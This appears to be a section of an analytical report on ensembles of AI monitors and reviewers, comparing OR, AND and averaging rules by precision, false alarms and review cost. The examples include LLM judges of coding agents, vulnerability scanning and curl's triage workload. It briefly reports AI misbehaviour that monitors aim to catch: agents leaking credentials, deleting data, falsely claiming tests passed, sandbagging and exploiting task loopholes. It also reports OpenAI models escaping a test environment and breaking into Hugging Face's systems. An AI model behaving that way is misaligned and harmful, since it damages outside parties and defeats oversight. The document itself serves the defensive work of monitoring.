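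An OR rule can avoid this if the developer sets each monitor's threshold from its own false-positive rate on harmless traffic, because an overconfident monitor then gets a higher threshold. Converting scores to p-values has the same effect. Both methods work only if the monitor's scores still distinguish between cases at the top of the scale. If a monitor gives the maximum score to 1% of harmless cases, no threshold can bring its false-positive rate down to 0.02% unless it is so high that the monitor never flags anything.

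### Language models use severity scales differently

Scores from language models have this problem. In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), 16 models scored 2,904 records of coding agents' work from 1 to 10, where 10 meant catastrophic and irreversible harm. The researchers had a language model insert failures, such as leaked credentials or unauthorised deletions, into real sessions. Some of the scoring models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, tended to give high scores, and Claude models tended to give lower ones.

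In one case, an agent committed a website token to a file after correctly noting that tokens of this type are public by design. The reference score was 2, but the judges' scores ranged from 1 to 8. In another, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug and write tests ran a full production pipeline, which made hard-to-reverse changes to live data. The reference score was 8, and the judges' scores ranged from 2 to 7.

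Apollo Research recommends an ensemble of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 for broad coverage. The three models scored the two cases as follows:

| Case | Reference | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public token | 2 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 3.7 |
| Production pipeline | 8 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 6.0 |

An OR rule with a common threshold of 7 flags both cases, and one with a threshold of 8 flags neither. The average score separates them clearly. Apollo Research chose these cases to illustrate disagreement, so they don't show how often this happens. But adjusting for a judge's general severity isn't always enough, because GPT-5.5 gave both cases the same score and no separate threshold for that model could tell them apart.

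Across the whole dataset, averaging different models worked better than running one model several times. Repeated runs cancel a judge's random variation but leave its bias, whereas different judges' biases can partly offset each other. The gain over the best single judge was small. The rank correlation with the reference scores was 0.90 for Opus 4.8 alone, 0.91 for the best pair and 0.92 for the best three. These figures overstate the improvement because Apollo Research selected the ensembles on the same data. The best pairs and trios always combined models from different companies, which is consistent with the correlated errors Apollo found among Claude models and among GPT models.

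These results don't show whether averaging would beat the OR rule in real monitoring. A rank correlation over all the scores is weak evidence of how well a method ranks the top few hundredths of a percent, where a monitor for rare misbehaviour has to operate. The reference scores also came from a pipeline of language models, so a judge could do well by sharing that pipeline's biases, though the researchers checked 100 of the pipeline's scores by hand and agreed with 99.

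The ten-point scale limits the OR rule, because each monitor needs a stricter threshold as the ensemble grows, and no threshold can be stricter than 10. Apollo Research notes that averaging the scores allows finer thresholds, since averages can take fractional values.

A judge's severity may also depend on which model it is judging. *X-AgentRed* (2026), a study that searches for situations where personal AI agents cause harm, used Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 to judge the same scenarios.

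| Agent tested | Harmful by either judge (OR) | Harmful by both judges (AND) | Harmful by Opus 5 | Harmful by GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.4% | 7.6% | 16.4% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33.2% | 18.0% | 28.8% | 22.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 60.8% | 31.6% | 52.8% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.0% | 19.6% | 46.0% | 23.6% |

Opus 5 judged every agent more strictly than GPT-5.6 did, except the one from Opus 5's own company. GPT-5.6 was most lenient, relative to Opus 5, towards the agent from GPT-5.6's own company. Four agents are too few to establish a pattern, but these results fit the earlier finding that judges give higher marks to models that resemble them. If the pattern is real, a threshold set on one company's agents may give a different false-positive rate on another's. The choice between OR and AND changed the measured rate of harm for Claude Opus 4.8 almost fourfold, and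 there is no way to tell which figure is closer to the truth without independent labels.

Judges also sometimes fail to produce a usable score. *RoPoLL* (2026), which studies panels of language-model judges, found that the smallest judge failed to give a readable score on 33% of the samples in one multilingual test. If the software records such a failure as a zero, it lowers the average and can hide a real case, while an OR rule loses only that judge's vote. If a judge instead fails by giving the maximum score, an OR rule turns every such failure into a false alarm. The median resists both kinds of failure if fewer than half of the judges fail, but it ignores any event that only a minority of the monitors can detect.

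## What measured ensembles of AI reviewers show

In the tests below, wherever the published figures allow the comparison, an OR rule caught more than its most precise reviewer did alone, but its flags were weaker evidence than that reviewer's. The loss in strength of evidence ranged from modest to nearly total. In several tests, changing one reviewer's instructions or threshold achieved more than adding other reviewers.

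The studies of code review and automated audit test an OR rule directly. The image-detector study's main ensemble uses a learned combination, but the study also tried a rule equivalent to OR. The largest benchmark of monitors tests 22 models but does not combine them.

To make the results comparable, this section converts each one to the precision it implies at 1% prevalence, where flagging cases at random would have a precision of 1%. The conversion assumes that harmless cases in real use resemble those in the test, which is doubtful for some of these studies.

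### Four agents that flag at chance

*MultiVer* (Rajan, 2026) combines four agents that examine Python code for security flaws, correctness, performance and style. Three of them can consult Claude Opus 4.5 after a quick search for known dangerous patterns. The paper's "union voting" rule flags a sample if the security agent or the correctness agent gives a warning. On 202 samples, 100 of them vulnerable, the system had a recall of 82.7%, slightly above the 81.3% reported for a version of GPT-3.5 trained on the task.

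The system also flagged 85.0% of the non-vulnerable samples. A flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.97, so it is no evidence that a sample is vulnerable. At 1% prevalence, precision would be 0.97%.

The published precision of 48.8% does not reveal this, because about half of the test set was vulnerable. A program that flagged every sample would have had a precision of 49.5%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 0.66, compared with 0.61 for the four agents. Rajan said the high recall came with about one false positive per true detection. That is correct for the test set, but at 1% prevalence there would be about 102 false positives per true detection. In a second test the system caught 111 of 121 samples, but every sample was vulnerable, so this test could not have exposed the problem.

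Other ways of running the agents gave much the same result:

| Configuration | Recall | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Precision at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union voting | 82.7% | 85.0% | 0.97 | 0.97% |
| Union voting, without retrieved examples | 92.0% | 94.1% | 0.98 | 0.98% |
| Weighted voting | 37.7% | 35.3% | 1.07 | 1.07% |

Weighted voting adds up the agents' verdicts, weighting each by the agent's past accuracy and confidence. It cut both rates by more than half and left the ratio close to 1. With about 100 samples of each kind, none of the three ratios is distinguishable from 1. The combination rule affects how many cases are flagged but adds no evidence beyond what the agents already have.

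The models with lower recall had higher likelihood ratios. GPT-4 without special training caught only 33.3% of the vulnerable samples, but its precision was 65.8%. Assuming that half of its test samples were vulnerable, this implies a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, meaning that it flagged vulnerable samples about 1.9 times as often as non-vulnerable ones. GPT-4 had the lowest recall and the highest likelihood ratio of the language models and systems compared, and the four-agent system was at the opposite extreme on both.

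The test was unusually hard because each harmless sample was a repaired version of vulnerable code. The two versions may differ by a single validation call, and the operation that looks dangerous appears in both. Most code in an ordinary project isn't like this, so the false-positive rate there could be much lower, but the study didn't measure it. Rajan calls the 85% false-positive rate the main constraint on deployment and suggests training on pairs of vulnerable and repaired code to reduce it. Rajan still considers the system suitable for security audits before release, where missing a flaw is worse than doing an unnecessary review. On this test, though, reviewing samples picked at random would have found about as many flaws per review as reviewing the ones the system flagged.

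### Reading the same code eight times

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) measured an OR rule over repeated readings by one model. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short Python functions, and GPT-5.6 Terra audited them. The sample had 110 defective functions, which passed the tests the auditor could see but failed hidden ones, and 150 correct functions, which passed both. A function counted as flagged if, in at least one reading, the auditor found a problem serious enough to block it.

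Recall rose from 10.7% with one reading to 30.0% with eight, and eight readings flagged 16.0% of the correct functions. Dong doesn't give the false-positive rate for one reading, but another published figure implies it. Going from one reading to eight added 1.68 percentage points of recall for every point added to the false-positive rate. Recall rose by 19.3 points, so the false-positive rate must have risen by about 11.5 points, from about 4.5% to 16.0%.

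1.68 is also the likelihood ratio of the flags that the extra readings added. This is lower than the ratio of 2.4 for a single reading, so the extra readings reduced precision, as the unique-flags test predicts. The loss is small given that recall nearly tripled, and many developers would accept it.

Dong also found that the trade-off between extra recall and extra false alarms hardly changed as readings accumulated. The ratio for the added flags was 1.67 after two readings, 1.63 after three and 1.68 after eight. In the running example, each new monitor's flags were less than half as informative as the previous monitor's because the ensemble soon caught nearly everything, which the auditor never came close to doing.

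If the eight readings had made independent errors, recall would have been about 60% and the false-positive rate about 31%. Both measured rates were about half as high, because the auditor tended to repeat its misses and its false alarms. It did so to about the same degree for each, so the likelihood ratio stayed close to the value expected under independence.

The result was worse in a second study, where a single reading already caught most defects. GPT-5.6 Terra audited 81 defective and 150 correct steps of scientific programs, again with eight readings of each step.

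| Code audited | Readings | Recall | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Precision at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1 | 10.7% | about 4.5% | 2.4 | 2.3% |
| General | 8 | 30.0% | 16.0% | 1.9 | 1.9% |
| Scientific | 1 | 61.7% | 19.8% | 3.1 | 3.1% |
| Scientific | 8 | 72.8% | 36.0% | 2.0 | 2.0% |

On the scientific code, seven more readings raised recall by 11.1 points and the false positive rate by 16.2 points. The added flags have a likelihood ratio of about 0.7, so a step that only the later readings flagged was less likely to be defective than a random step. The second study fits the theory better than the first, since fewer defects remain for extra readings to find when recall starts high.

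The exact ratios are uncertain. For eight readings of the general code, the 95% intervals are 20% to 41% for recall and 10% to 22% for the false-positive rate. Some of the labels are also open to dispute, because the written specification often didn't settle what the hidden tests required.

### More models, or one model with a lower bar

Dong tried both options on the same 110 defective and 150 correct functions, so they can be compared directly. One test pooled 20 readings from three models under an OR rule: the original eight by GPT-5.6 Terra, eight by Claude Haiku 4.5 and four by GPT-6 Astra. In another, GPT-5.6 Terra worked alone, with an extra one-sentence instruction to look for what the visible tests don't cover. In a third, Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked alone, and any finding, however minor, counted as a flag.

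| Set-up | Defective functions flagged | Correct functions flagged | Likelihood ratio | Precision at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, 8 readings | 33 (30.0%) | 24 (16.0%) | 1.9 | 1.9% |
| Three models pooled, 20 readings | 53 (48.2%) | 54 (36.0%) | 1.3 | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra with the extra sentence, 8 readings | 67 (60.9%) | 55 (36.7%) | 1.7 | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, any finding, 8 readings | 65 (59.1%) | 51 (34.0%) | 1.7 | 1.7% |
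| GPT-6 Astra, 4 readings | 36 (32.7%) | 16 (10.7%) | 3.1 | 3.0% |

One model with an extra sentence caught 14 more defective functions than three pooled models, with almost the same number of false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also did better than the pool when minor findings counted. Under the original rule, it had flagged only 4 defective functions and 5 correct ones, so its low recall came mostly from how it graded its findings. Dong had not planned this second comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the first.

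Compared with the eight readings by GPT-5.6 Terra, the pool flagged 20 more defective functions and 30 more correct ones. These extra flags have a likelihood ratio of 0.91, so they are no evidence of a defect. GPT-6 Astra had the best ratio in the table by itself, but adding it together with Claude Haiku 4.5 lowered the ensemble's ratio. At least 14 of the 30 new false alarms came from Claude Haiku 4.5 alone, since GPT-6 Astra flagged only 16 correct functions. The published totals don't show what GPT-6 Astra would have added without Claude Haiku 4.5.

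*Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* found something similar with Qwen3, the cautious model from the earlier example. Adding other components under OR raised F1 only to 0.662, but adjusting Qwen3's thresholds on separate data raised its F1 from 0.56 to 0.80 on the held-out messages. F1 on a balanced set is a poor guide to precision in real traffic, but the comparison suggests that a developer whose monitor has low recall should try recalibrating it before adding others.

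Changing the instructions can also lower the false-positive rate. For the scientific code figures in the earlier table, the auditor was instructed to judge one step of a program. An earlier version of the task opened with the whole problem, and the auditor flagged 68.7% of the correct steps over eight readings, sometimes because a single step didn't solve the whole problem. Naming the step as the task cut this to 36.0%, but recall also fell, from 87.7% to 72.8%. The likelihood ratio rose from 1.3 to 2.0, a bigger improvement than any OR combination in that study produced.

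### A fixed check paired with a model

The most successful OR ensemble in these studies combined a model with ordinary code. Dong built 280 samples of 120 rows each from four tables of physical-science measurements, and put a deliberate fault in half of the samples, such as mixed units, duplicated rows or swapped columns. A validator applied fixed checks based on the documentation, such as whether a quantity lay within its stated range. GPT-5.6 Terra read each sample four times.

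| Reviewer | Faulty samples flagged, of 140 | Clean samples flagged, of 140 | Likelihood ratio | Precision at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validator | 92 (65.7%) | 0 | no false alarms | no false alarms |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65 (46.4%) | 4 (2.9%) | 16 | 14% |
| Either (OR) | 112 (80.0%) | 4 (2.9%) | 28 | 22% |

If the two reviewers had missed faults independently, the OR rule would have caught 81.6%, so their misses overlapped very little beyond chance. Misses also overlapped very little beyond chance when fixed rules were combined with a language model in the earlier test on agents' actions. The validator caught duplicated rows, all of which the model missed, while the model caught mixed units and swapped columns that broke no fixed rule. In one sample, the model flagged an average radius of 1.6 picometres as impossible for three atoms whose radii spanned 135 picometres. The fault had converted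 only the average to a different unit.

Combining the two reviewers with the OR rule gave higher precision than the model alone but lower precision than the validator alone. The validator's 47 unique flags were all on faulty samples, so adding them to the model's flags raised the likelihood ratio from 16 to 28. The model's unique flags fell on 20 faulty and 4 clean samples, a ratio of 5, which is still useful evidence but lowered the validator's likelihood ratio. The four false alarms were all requests for fuller column descriptions in one table's documentation, so someone could probably have removed them by editing that page.

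The 80% recall is probably optimistic for real data, because Dong inserted the faults and the validator's checks covered four of the seven types by design. Zero false alarms in 140 clean samples is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 2%.

A third reviewer, Claude Haiku 4.5, flagged 67 of the 140 clean samples, often because it misread the file and reported missing columns or the wrong number of rows. Adding it to the OR rule would raise the false-positive rate to at least 48%. Even with perfect recall, precision at 1% prevalence would be at most 2.1%, compared with 22% without it.

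Another test used fixed checks and a model to find false numbers in short reports of scientific results. The fixed checks flagged all 49 reports that disagreed with their own records, but none of the 25 in which someone had entered the same wrong number everywhere. The model flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the correct answer from the code. It had also seen the fixed checks' results and flagged everything they had caught, so an OR rule would have caught no more false reports than the model alone. The model also flagged 12 of 74 clean reports, although Dong inspected them and judged that 8 had real defects.

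### The same accuracy at a very different precision

In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) built an ensemble of three detectors to identify AI-generated images. The ensemble combined the detectors' five scores using gradient-boosted trees, a learned model that can weigh the scores differently depending on their pattern, rather than an OR rule. The team tested the ensemble on 1,000 real and 1,000 AI-generated faces and compared it with its best detector, AIDE-PROGAN.

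| Detector or combination | Fakes flagged, of 1,000 | Real images flagged, of 1,000 | Accuracy | Likelihood ratio | Precision at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE-PROGAN alone | 901 | 7 | 94.7% | 129 | 56.5% |
| Learned ensemble | 960 | 66 | 94.7% | 15 | 12.8% |

The ensemble caught 59 more fakes and raised 59 more false alarms, so the two had the same accuracy on a balanced set. At 1% prevalence, real images outnumber fakes by 99 to 1, and each extra hit would come with about 99 extra false alarms. A balanced test can hide this loss of precision, which isn't confined to OR rules.

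Singh and colleagues had trained the ensemble on other images. When they retrained it on faces from the test collection, using separate images for training and testing, its accuracy rose to 98.05%, well above that of the best single detector. The published figures imply a recall of about 98% and a false-positive rate of 2.0%. At 1% prevalence, precision would be about 33%, below that detector's 56.5%. A developer choosing by accuracy at the usual threshold of 0.5 would therefore have picked the less precise option. A stricter threshold might well have closed the gap, because the retrained ensemble ranked images slightly better overall.

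These rates would not hold for other images. The real and AI-generated faces had different compression settings, and the detectors may have relied on that difference to tell them apart. On a second collection of 80 screenshots, the results of the ensemble and of every individual detector were indistinguishable from chance.

The learned ensemble also handled missing scores badly. On an image of a single pixel, four of the five scores were missing, and the one remaining detector gave a probability of 0.019 that the image was fake. The ensemble gave a probability of 0.9985. It had not been trained on missing scores, and with no scores at all it gave an even higher probability that an image was fake. The three scores from AIDE models went missing together because those models prepare images in the same way. Singh and colleagues found that requiring scores from at least two different kinds of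 detector, and averaging the scores that remained, prevented both errors they had observed.

### One trigger-happy member is enough

Singh and colleagues also tried flagging an image if the highest of the five scores passed 0.5, which is an OR rule with the same threshold for every detector. Accuracy fell to 71.85%. One detector, Nonescape, caught 98.8% of the fakes alone, so the OR rule must have caught at least that many. Together with the accuracy, this implies that the rule flagged 55% to 56% of the real images. Its likelihood ratio is about 1.8, compared with 129 for the best detector, and its precision would be 1.8% if 1% of images were fake.

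The researchers blame Nonescape, the largest source of false alarms, which flagged 396 real images. But the other detectors added at least 155 more false alarms and could have found at most 12 more fakes. If the five detectors' false alarms were independent, their individual rates would give a combined false-positive rate of 54.7%. The actual rate was very close to that, so these detectors behaved almost like independent monitors on real images.

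A single threshold suited the detectors badly. The most accurate threshold ranged from 0.06 for one detector to 0.88 for Nonescape, and setting them separately would have removed many of the false alarms. The rule for combining scores also mattered. The AUROC, which doesn't depend on any single threshold, was 0.963 for the highest score, 0.969 for majority voting and 0.991 for the average, which agrees with the theory for detectors that all look for the same thing. The best detector alone reached 0.996, higher than any of these simple combinations.

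*StepShield* tested two monitors individually that would make an even worse OR rule. A language-model judge had a recall of 95.4% and a false-positive rate of 5.6%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 17 and a precision of 15% at 1% prevalence. A pattern-based monitor had a recall of 86% but flagged 78% of the harmless runs. Both seem worth including if judged only by recall, but combining them with an OR rule would give a false-positive rate of at least 78%, and precision at 1% prevalence could not exceed 1.3% even if the pair caught all the misbehaviour.

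### Requiring more sources to agree

The citation benchmark from Kim and colleagues directly compares OR with stricter rules, although it combines bibliographic databases rather than AI reviewers. The table adds a rule that is between the two described earlier in strictness and flags a reference if at least two of the three databases lack it.

| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Precision at 1% |
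|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing from any database (OR) | 83.5% | 72.9% | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| Missing from at least two | 41.7% | 20.1% | 2.1 | 2.1% |
| Missing from all three (AND) | 25.1% | 4.9% | 5.1 | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 90.6% | 15.4% | 5.9 | 5.6% |

Requiring one more database to agree raises the likelihood ratio and lowers recall, as the theory of k-of-n rules predicts when all votes are evidence in the same direction. The likelihood ratio rises by much less than the factor of about 300 per vote in the running example, because several databases often lack the same valid reference and a single missing entry is weak evidence that a reference is invalid.

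Claude Opus 4.7, working without any database, caught more than the OR rule did, with about a fifth of the OR rule's false-positive rate. It also had a higher likelihood ratio than the AND rule. No way of counting the databases' votes made up for how weak the individual votes were.

### Few misses often mean many false alarms

*AutoMonitor-Bench* tested 22 language models individually, not as an ensemble, on 1,505 pairs of responses, one showing misbehaviour and the other harmless. Models with lower miss rates tended to have higher false-positive rates (correlation −0.54). This result is relevant to choosing the members of an ensemble because it suggests that models differ partly in how readily they flag responses, and not only in how well they tell the two kinds apart.

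Choosing the monitors with the highest recall for an OR rule will therefore tend to include those with the most false alarms. The correlation is only moderate, though, and some models did fairly well on both measures. Among the citation checkers, for example, DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91.1% of invented references, about the same as Claude Opus 4.7, but its false-positive rate was 70.2%, more than four times that of Opus.

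The same trade-off appeared when the researchers changed a monitor's instructions. Asking it to quote evidence reduced misses of open safety violations but sharply increased false alarms. The researchers suggest that monitors over-interpret suspicious text when they are required to quote evidence. Quoting helped little with sycophancy, where the evidence is usually spread throughout the response. Adding worked examples to the instructions also lowered the miss rate, but this mostly came with more false alarms.

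Combining models helps less when they already agree with each other. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) tested models that decide which papers belong in a literature review. The models agreed closely, scoring 0.864 on a scale that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1, but they were often wrong, so the researchers expected little from combining them. They also describe an earlier study that kept a paper if either model would include it, which raised recall and lowered precision. High agreement alone doesn't rule out a benefit from combining models, because it partly reflects shared correct answers, as the study of 24 open-weight monitors found. *Ensemble Monitoring for AI Control* reports that ensembles of diverse small monitors detected misaligned actions better than single monitors or ensembles of identical ones.

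One way to get diverse monitors is to train each on a different kind of misbehaviour. *AutoMonitor-Bench* reports that training a small Qwen3 model on insecure code cut its miss rate on new examples from 59% to zero, with a false-positive rate of 3%. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 33 and a precision of 25% at 1% prevalence. But the same model missed 86% of the coding cases in which an AI exploited loopholes in its task, so it would need to be combined with monitors trained on other kinds of misbehaviour.

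A second copy, trained on sycophantic answers, missed little in almost every category but flagged between 64% and 93% of harmless responses, depending on the category. Under an OR rule, this copy's false alarms alone would limit precision to about 1.6% when prevalence is 1%, however good the other specialists were. A developer who builds an ensemble this way has to measure each specialist's false alarms on everything it will read, including harmless cases in other specialists' subjects.

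## What false alarms and misses cost in vulnerability triage and in AI monitoring

Precision alone doesn't determine whether an OR rule is worth using, because dismissing a false alarm may take ten minutes or several days. Programmers who check suspected software flaws spend a lot of time on each flag, and even a correct flag may concern a flaw that would never hurt anyone. A company that reads AI transcripts can accept much lower precision, provided its reviewers stay attentive and reach the real cases in time.

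### When another review is worth its cost

A review is worthwhile if the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost. Let p be the probability that the flagged case is real, D the damage if nobody acts on it, r the chance that a reviewer recognises a real case in time to prevent that damage, and c the cost of the review. The condition is:

p × r × D > c

The earlier calculation of how many votes to require assumed that reviews always work (r = 1). In practice, a reviewer may misjudge a case or reach it too late. If r is 0.5, a case must be twice as likely to be real to justify the same review.

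When a developer is deciding whether to add a monitor, p should be the precision of the new monitor's unique flags, since those are the only extra cases to review. In the running example, the second to fifth monitors find 39 more harmful transcripts and raise about 507 false alarms for each of those transcripts. The flags they add therefore have a precision of 0.2%, half the ensemble's average of 0.4%.

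The table shows how many working hours it would take to dismiss each monitor's false alarms, assuming either ten minutes each, which is plausible for a transcript, or eight hours each, which is plausible for a suspected software flaw.

| Monitor added | False alarms per further hit | Hours per further hit, at 10 minutes each | Hours per further hit, at 8 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 83 | 14 | 670 |
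| Second | 207 | 35 | 1,700 |
| Third | 516 | 86 | 4,100 |
| Fourth | 1,280 | 214 | 10,200 |
| Fifth | 3,190 | 532 | 25,500 |

Suppose reviewers cost $100 an hour, never miss a harmful transcript they review, and prevent $20,000 of damage with each one they catch. With ten-minute reviews, each additional hit from the third monitor costs $8,600, each from the fourth $21,400 and each from the fifth $53,000. The company should therefore stop at three monitors, even though all five together cost an average of only about $4,200 per hit.

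### Checking whether a flag is real

A programmer can often test a suspected vulnerability by running the code to see if it fails as predicted. Reviewers did this on a large scale in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in important software with its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and paid outside security firms to check the results. The firms reproduced each problem, reassessed its severity and wrote a report for the project's maintainers.

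Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), covers the findings the model rated high or critical. By November, Anthropic (2026) had a public dashboard covering findings of every severity from several Claude models.

| | May 2026, rated high or critical | November 2026, all severities |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (90.6%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |

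A precision above 90% is high compared with the figures in earlier sections, but it was measured late in the search, after the model had read the code and picked out what looked wrong. A monitor's prevalence, by contrast, is the share of misbehaviour in everything it reads. A fair comparison would match raw transcripts with raw stretches of code, and nobody knows what share of those stretches contain a serious flaw.

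The 94.2% also covers only the findings that the firms had reviewed, about 17% of the total according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic prioritises severe findings, so the rest could have a different precision. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts flaws as true positives even if someone had already reported them or the maintainers don't intend to fix them.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) argues that 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings cast doubt on the 94.2% rate. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, interprets the duplicates as flaws that other people found first. Anthropic defines a duplicate in this record as a bug that its own models reported twice. Such a bug can be real, so the duplicates don't show that the rate is wrong, though someone may still have had to check the same bug again.

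Precision is lower if only serious flaws count as true positives, rather than all real ones. In the May figures, reviewers confirmed only 62.4% of the assessed findings as high or critical. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, by VulnCheck researcher Garrity (2026), compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two categories, while the maintainers put 51.3% in those categories. Inflated severity ratings make D too high in the decision rule, so too many reviews look worthwhile.

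Whether a finding counts as a false alarm depends a lot on who judges it, as the case of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, shows. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, has published unusually detailed accounts of triaging vulnerability reports. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic gave curl five findings from Mythos Preview. According to Garrity, three were false positives, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability.

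In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single e-mail (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Anthropic rated 44 of them low severity and one medium. They came with reproducers (small programs or inputs that trigger the problem). Four days later, 34 of the reports were public. VulnCheck says curl had decided that 19 of these were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to judge nine. KIberblick traces that count to a social-media post by Stenberg. If the count is right, precision for the 34 public reports will end up between 18% and 44%, depending on how many of the remaining nine are confirmed.

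Many programmers have already searched curl for flaws, so the remaining ones are probably rarer than in most projects. But the larger reason for the gap seems to be the definition of a vulnerability. A reproducer proves that the code does something unexpected, but a maintainer still has to judge whether this could hurt anyone. Stenberg (2026) complains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that AI models find strange combinations of options that trigger a fault but that no real application would use. For such a report, p can be close to 1 and D close to zero, and then the review isn't worth the effort, however precise the scanner is.

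Some AI misbehaviour is as easy to check as a crash. If an agent claims it passed tests it never ran, a reviewer can read the log or run the tests. It is much harder to tell whether an agent did poor work on purpose, because the same output could come from an honest mistake and there is nothing to reproduce.

Full investigations are expensive. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the summer of 2026, after OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six. Their AI-assisted analysis of about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries cost roughly $400,000. Dismissing an ordinary false alarm takes far less time and money, but a flag that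 a reviewer can't dismiss may lead to a similar investigation.

### Who pays for a false alarm

Whoever runs a vulnerability scanner decides how much evidence to require before reporting a flaw, but the software's maintainers do much of the checking. If sending a report takes almost no effort, the sender has little reason to hold back a doubtful one. Anthropic takes on some of this work when it pays outside firms to check findings before reporting them. But by November, 3,225 of the 5,087 findings it had reported had gone to maintainers without that independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them that way.

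Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, writes that assessing a curl vulnerability report takes anything from hours to several days and usually involves several members of a seven-person security team. At that time the team got three or four reports a week. By May 2026 it was getting more than one a day, according to a Stenberg post quoted in Willison (2026), *The pressure*. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, describes a stretch in October of about ten new reports a day, which took up most of his working week. If each report took eight person-hours, ten reports a day would need 80 hours of work, and seven people working full time can supply 56.

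The reports had improved over the same period. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, put the share that were real vulnerabilities at 15% to 16%, back at or above its level before the wave of AI-written junk. Many of the other reports identified ordinary bugs. Better precision didn't reduce the curl team's workload, because the volume of reports rose and a correct report takes more work than a false one. Once the team accepts a vulnerability, it has to agree on a severity, write a fix and publish an advisory.

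The team also can't ignore weak reports. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, says the AI-assisted reports are typically accurate but wordy, and argues that ignoring real flaws would betray curl's users. If the team refuses to register a genuine but trivial vulnerability, someone else can appeal and get it registered. So in late October 2026 the team began handling all low and medium reports in public, hoping that outsiders would share the work. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the minor flaws.

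If 15.5% of reports to curl are vulnerabilities, the team handles about 5.5 other reports for each one, which takes 44 hours at eight hours per report. The OR of five monitors in the running example has a precision of only 0.4%, but its false alarms take a similar 42 hours per hit if each transcript takes ten minutes to review. The comparison is rough because both totals depend on assumed handling times.

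An organisation that searches its own code both chooses the threshold and deals with the consequences. Most of Glasswing's partners work this way. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's total for the programme, at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic also found that companies patched their own code faster than open-source projects did, largely because open-source fixes usually depended on volunteers.

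A company that monitors its own AI agents is in a similar position on false alarms, since it pays the reviewers and loses the work that a wrongly blocked agent would have done. But outsiders can bear much of the damage from misses, as Hugging Face did. AI companies therefore have some reason to accept too many misses, while people who report flaws in other people's software have some reason to send too many false alarms. Misses can also hurt the AI company, which limits its incentive to accept them. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident had caused it great cost and delayed its research.

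### Catching a case in time

A late review can still prevent most of the harm from a software flaw. The flaw stays in the code until somebody fixes it, and attackers may not find it for years, if ever. VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. This suggests that a review next week is usually nearly as good as one today, although some of the other 440 might have done damage if maintainers hadn't fixed them in time.

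AI agents act faster than people can review them. Charnock and colleagues note that companies often run their monitors after the agent has acted, so a harmful action may already have happened when someone reads the transcript. A reviewer can still restore a test that the agent weakened, so r remains high in that case. But if the agent published a password or attacked another company, the review can only limit the damage and help prevent the next case.

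Blocking the action at the moment of the flag avoids this delay, but every false alarm then interrupts legitimate work. If blocking always prevents the damage D and a wrongly blocked action costs B, it is worthwhile when:

p × D > (1 − p) × B

With one monitor from the running example, this requires the damage to be at least 83 times the harm from a wrong interruption. For the flags that the other four monitors add, the damage has to be about 507 times that harm. An ensemble could therefore block on strong evidence and leave weaker flags for later review. It could also vary the threshold by action, so that a weak flag is enough to stop an agent from deleting a database but not from editing a draft.

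A miss also matters less when there will be another chance to catch the agent. Suppose an agent misbehaves in three separate transcripts, and one monitor has an independent 60% chance of catching it each time. The monitor then has a 93.6% chance of catching it at least once. Three such monitors reading a single transcript would have the same recall, but three times the false alarms. Modest recall can therefore be enough for a developer who wants to find out which models engage in frequent, minor misbehaviour, such as overselling.

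This reasoning fails in two important cases. First, a monitor that can't recognise a kind of misbehaviour at all will miss the third instance for the same reason it missed the first. Second, a single act may do all the damage. An OR rule makes most sense in the second case, where a developer has only one chance to catch the act and needs recall to be as high as possible.

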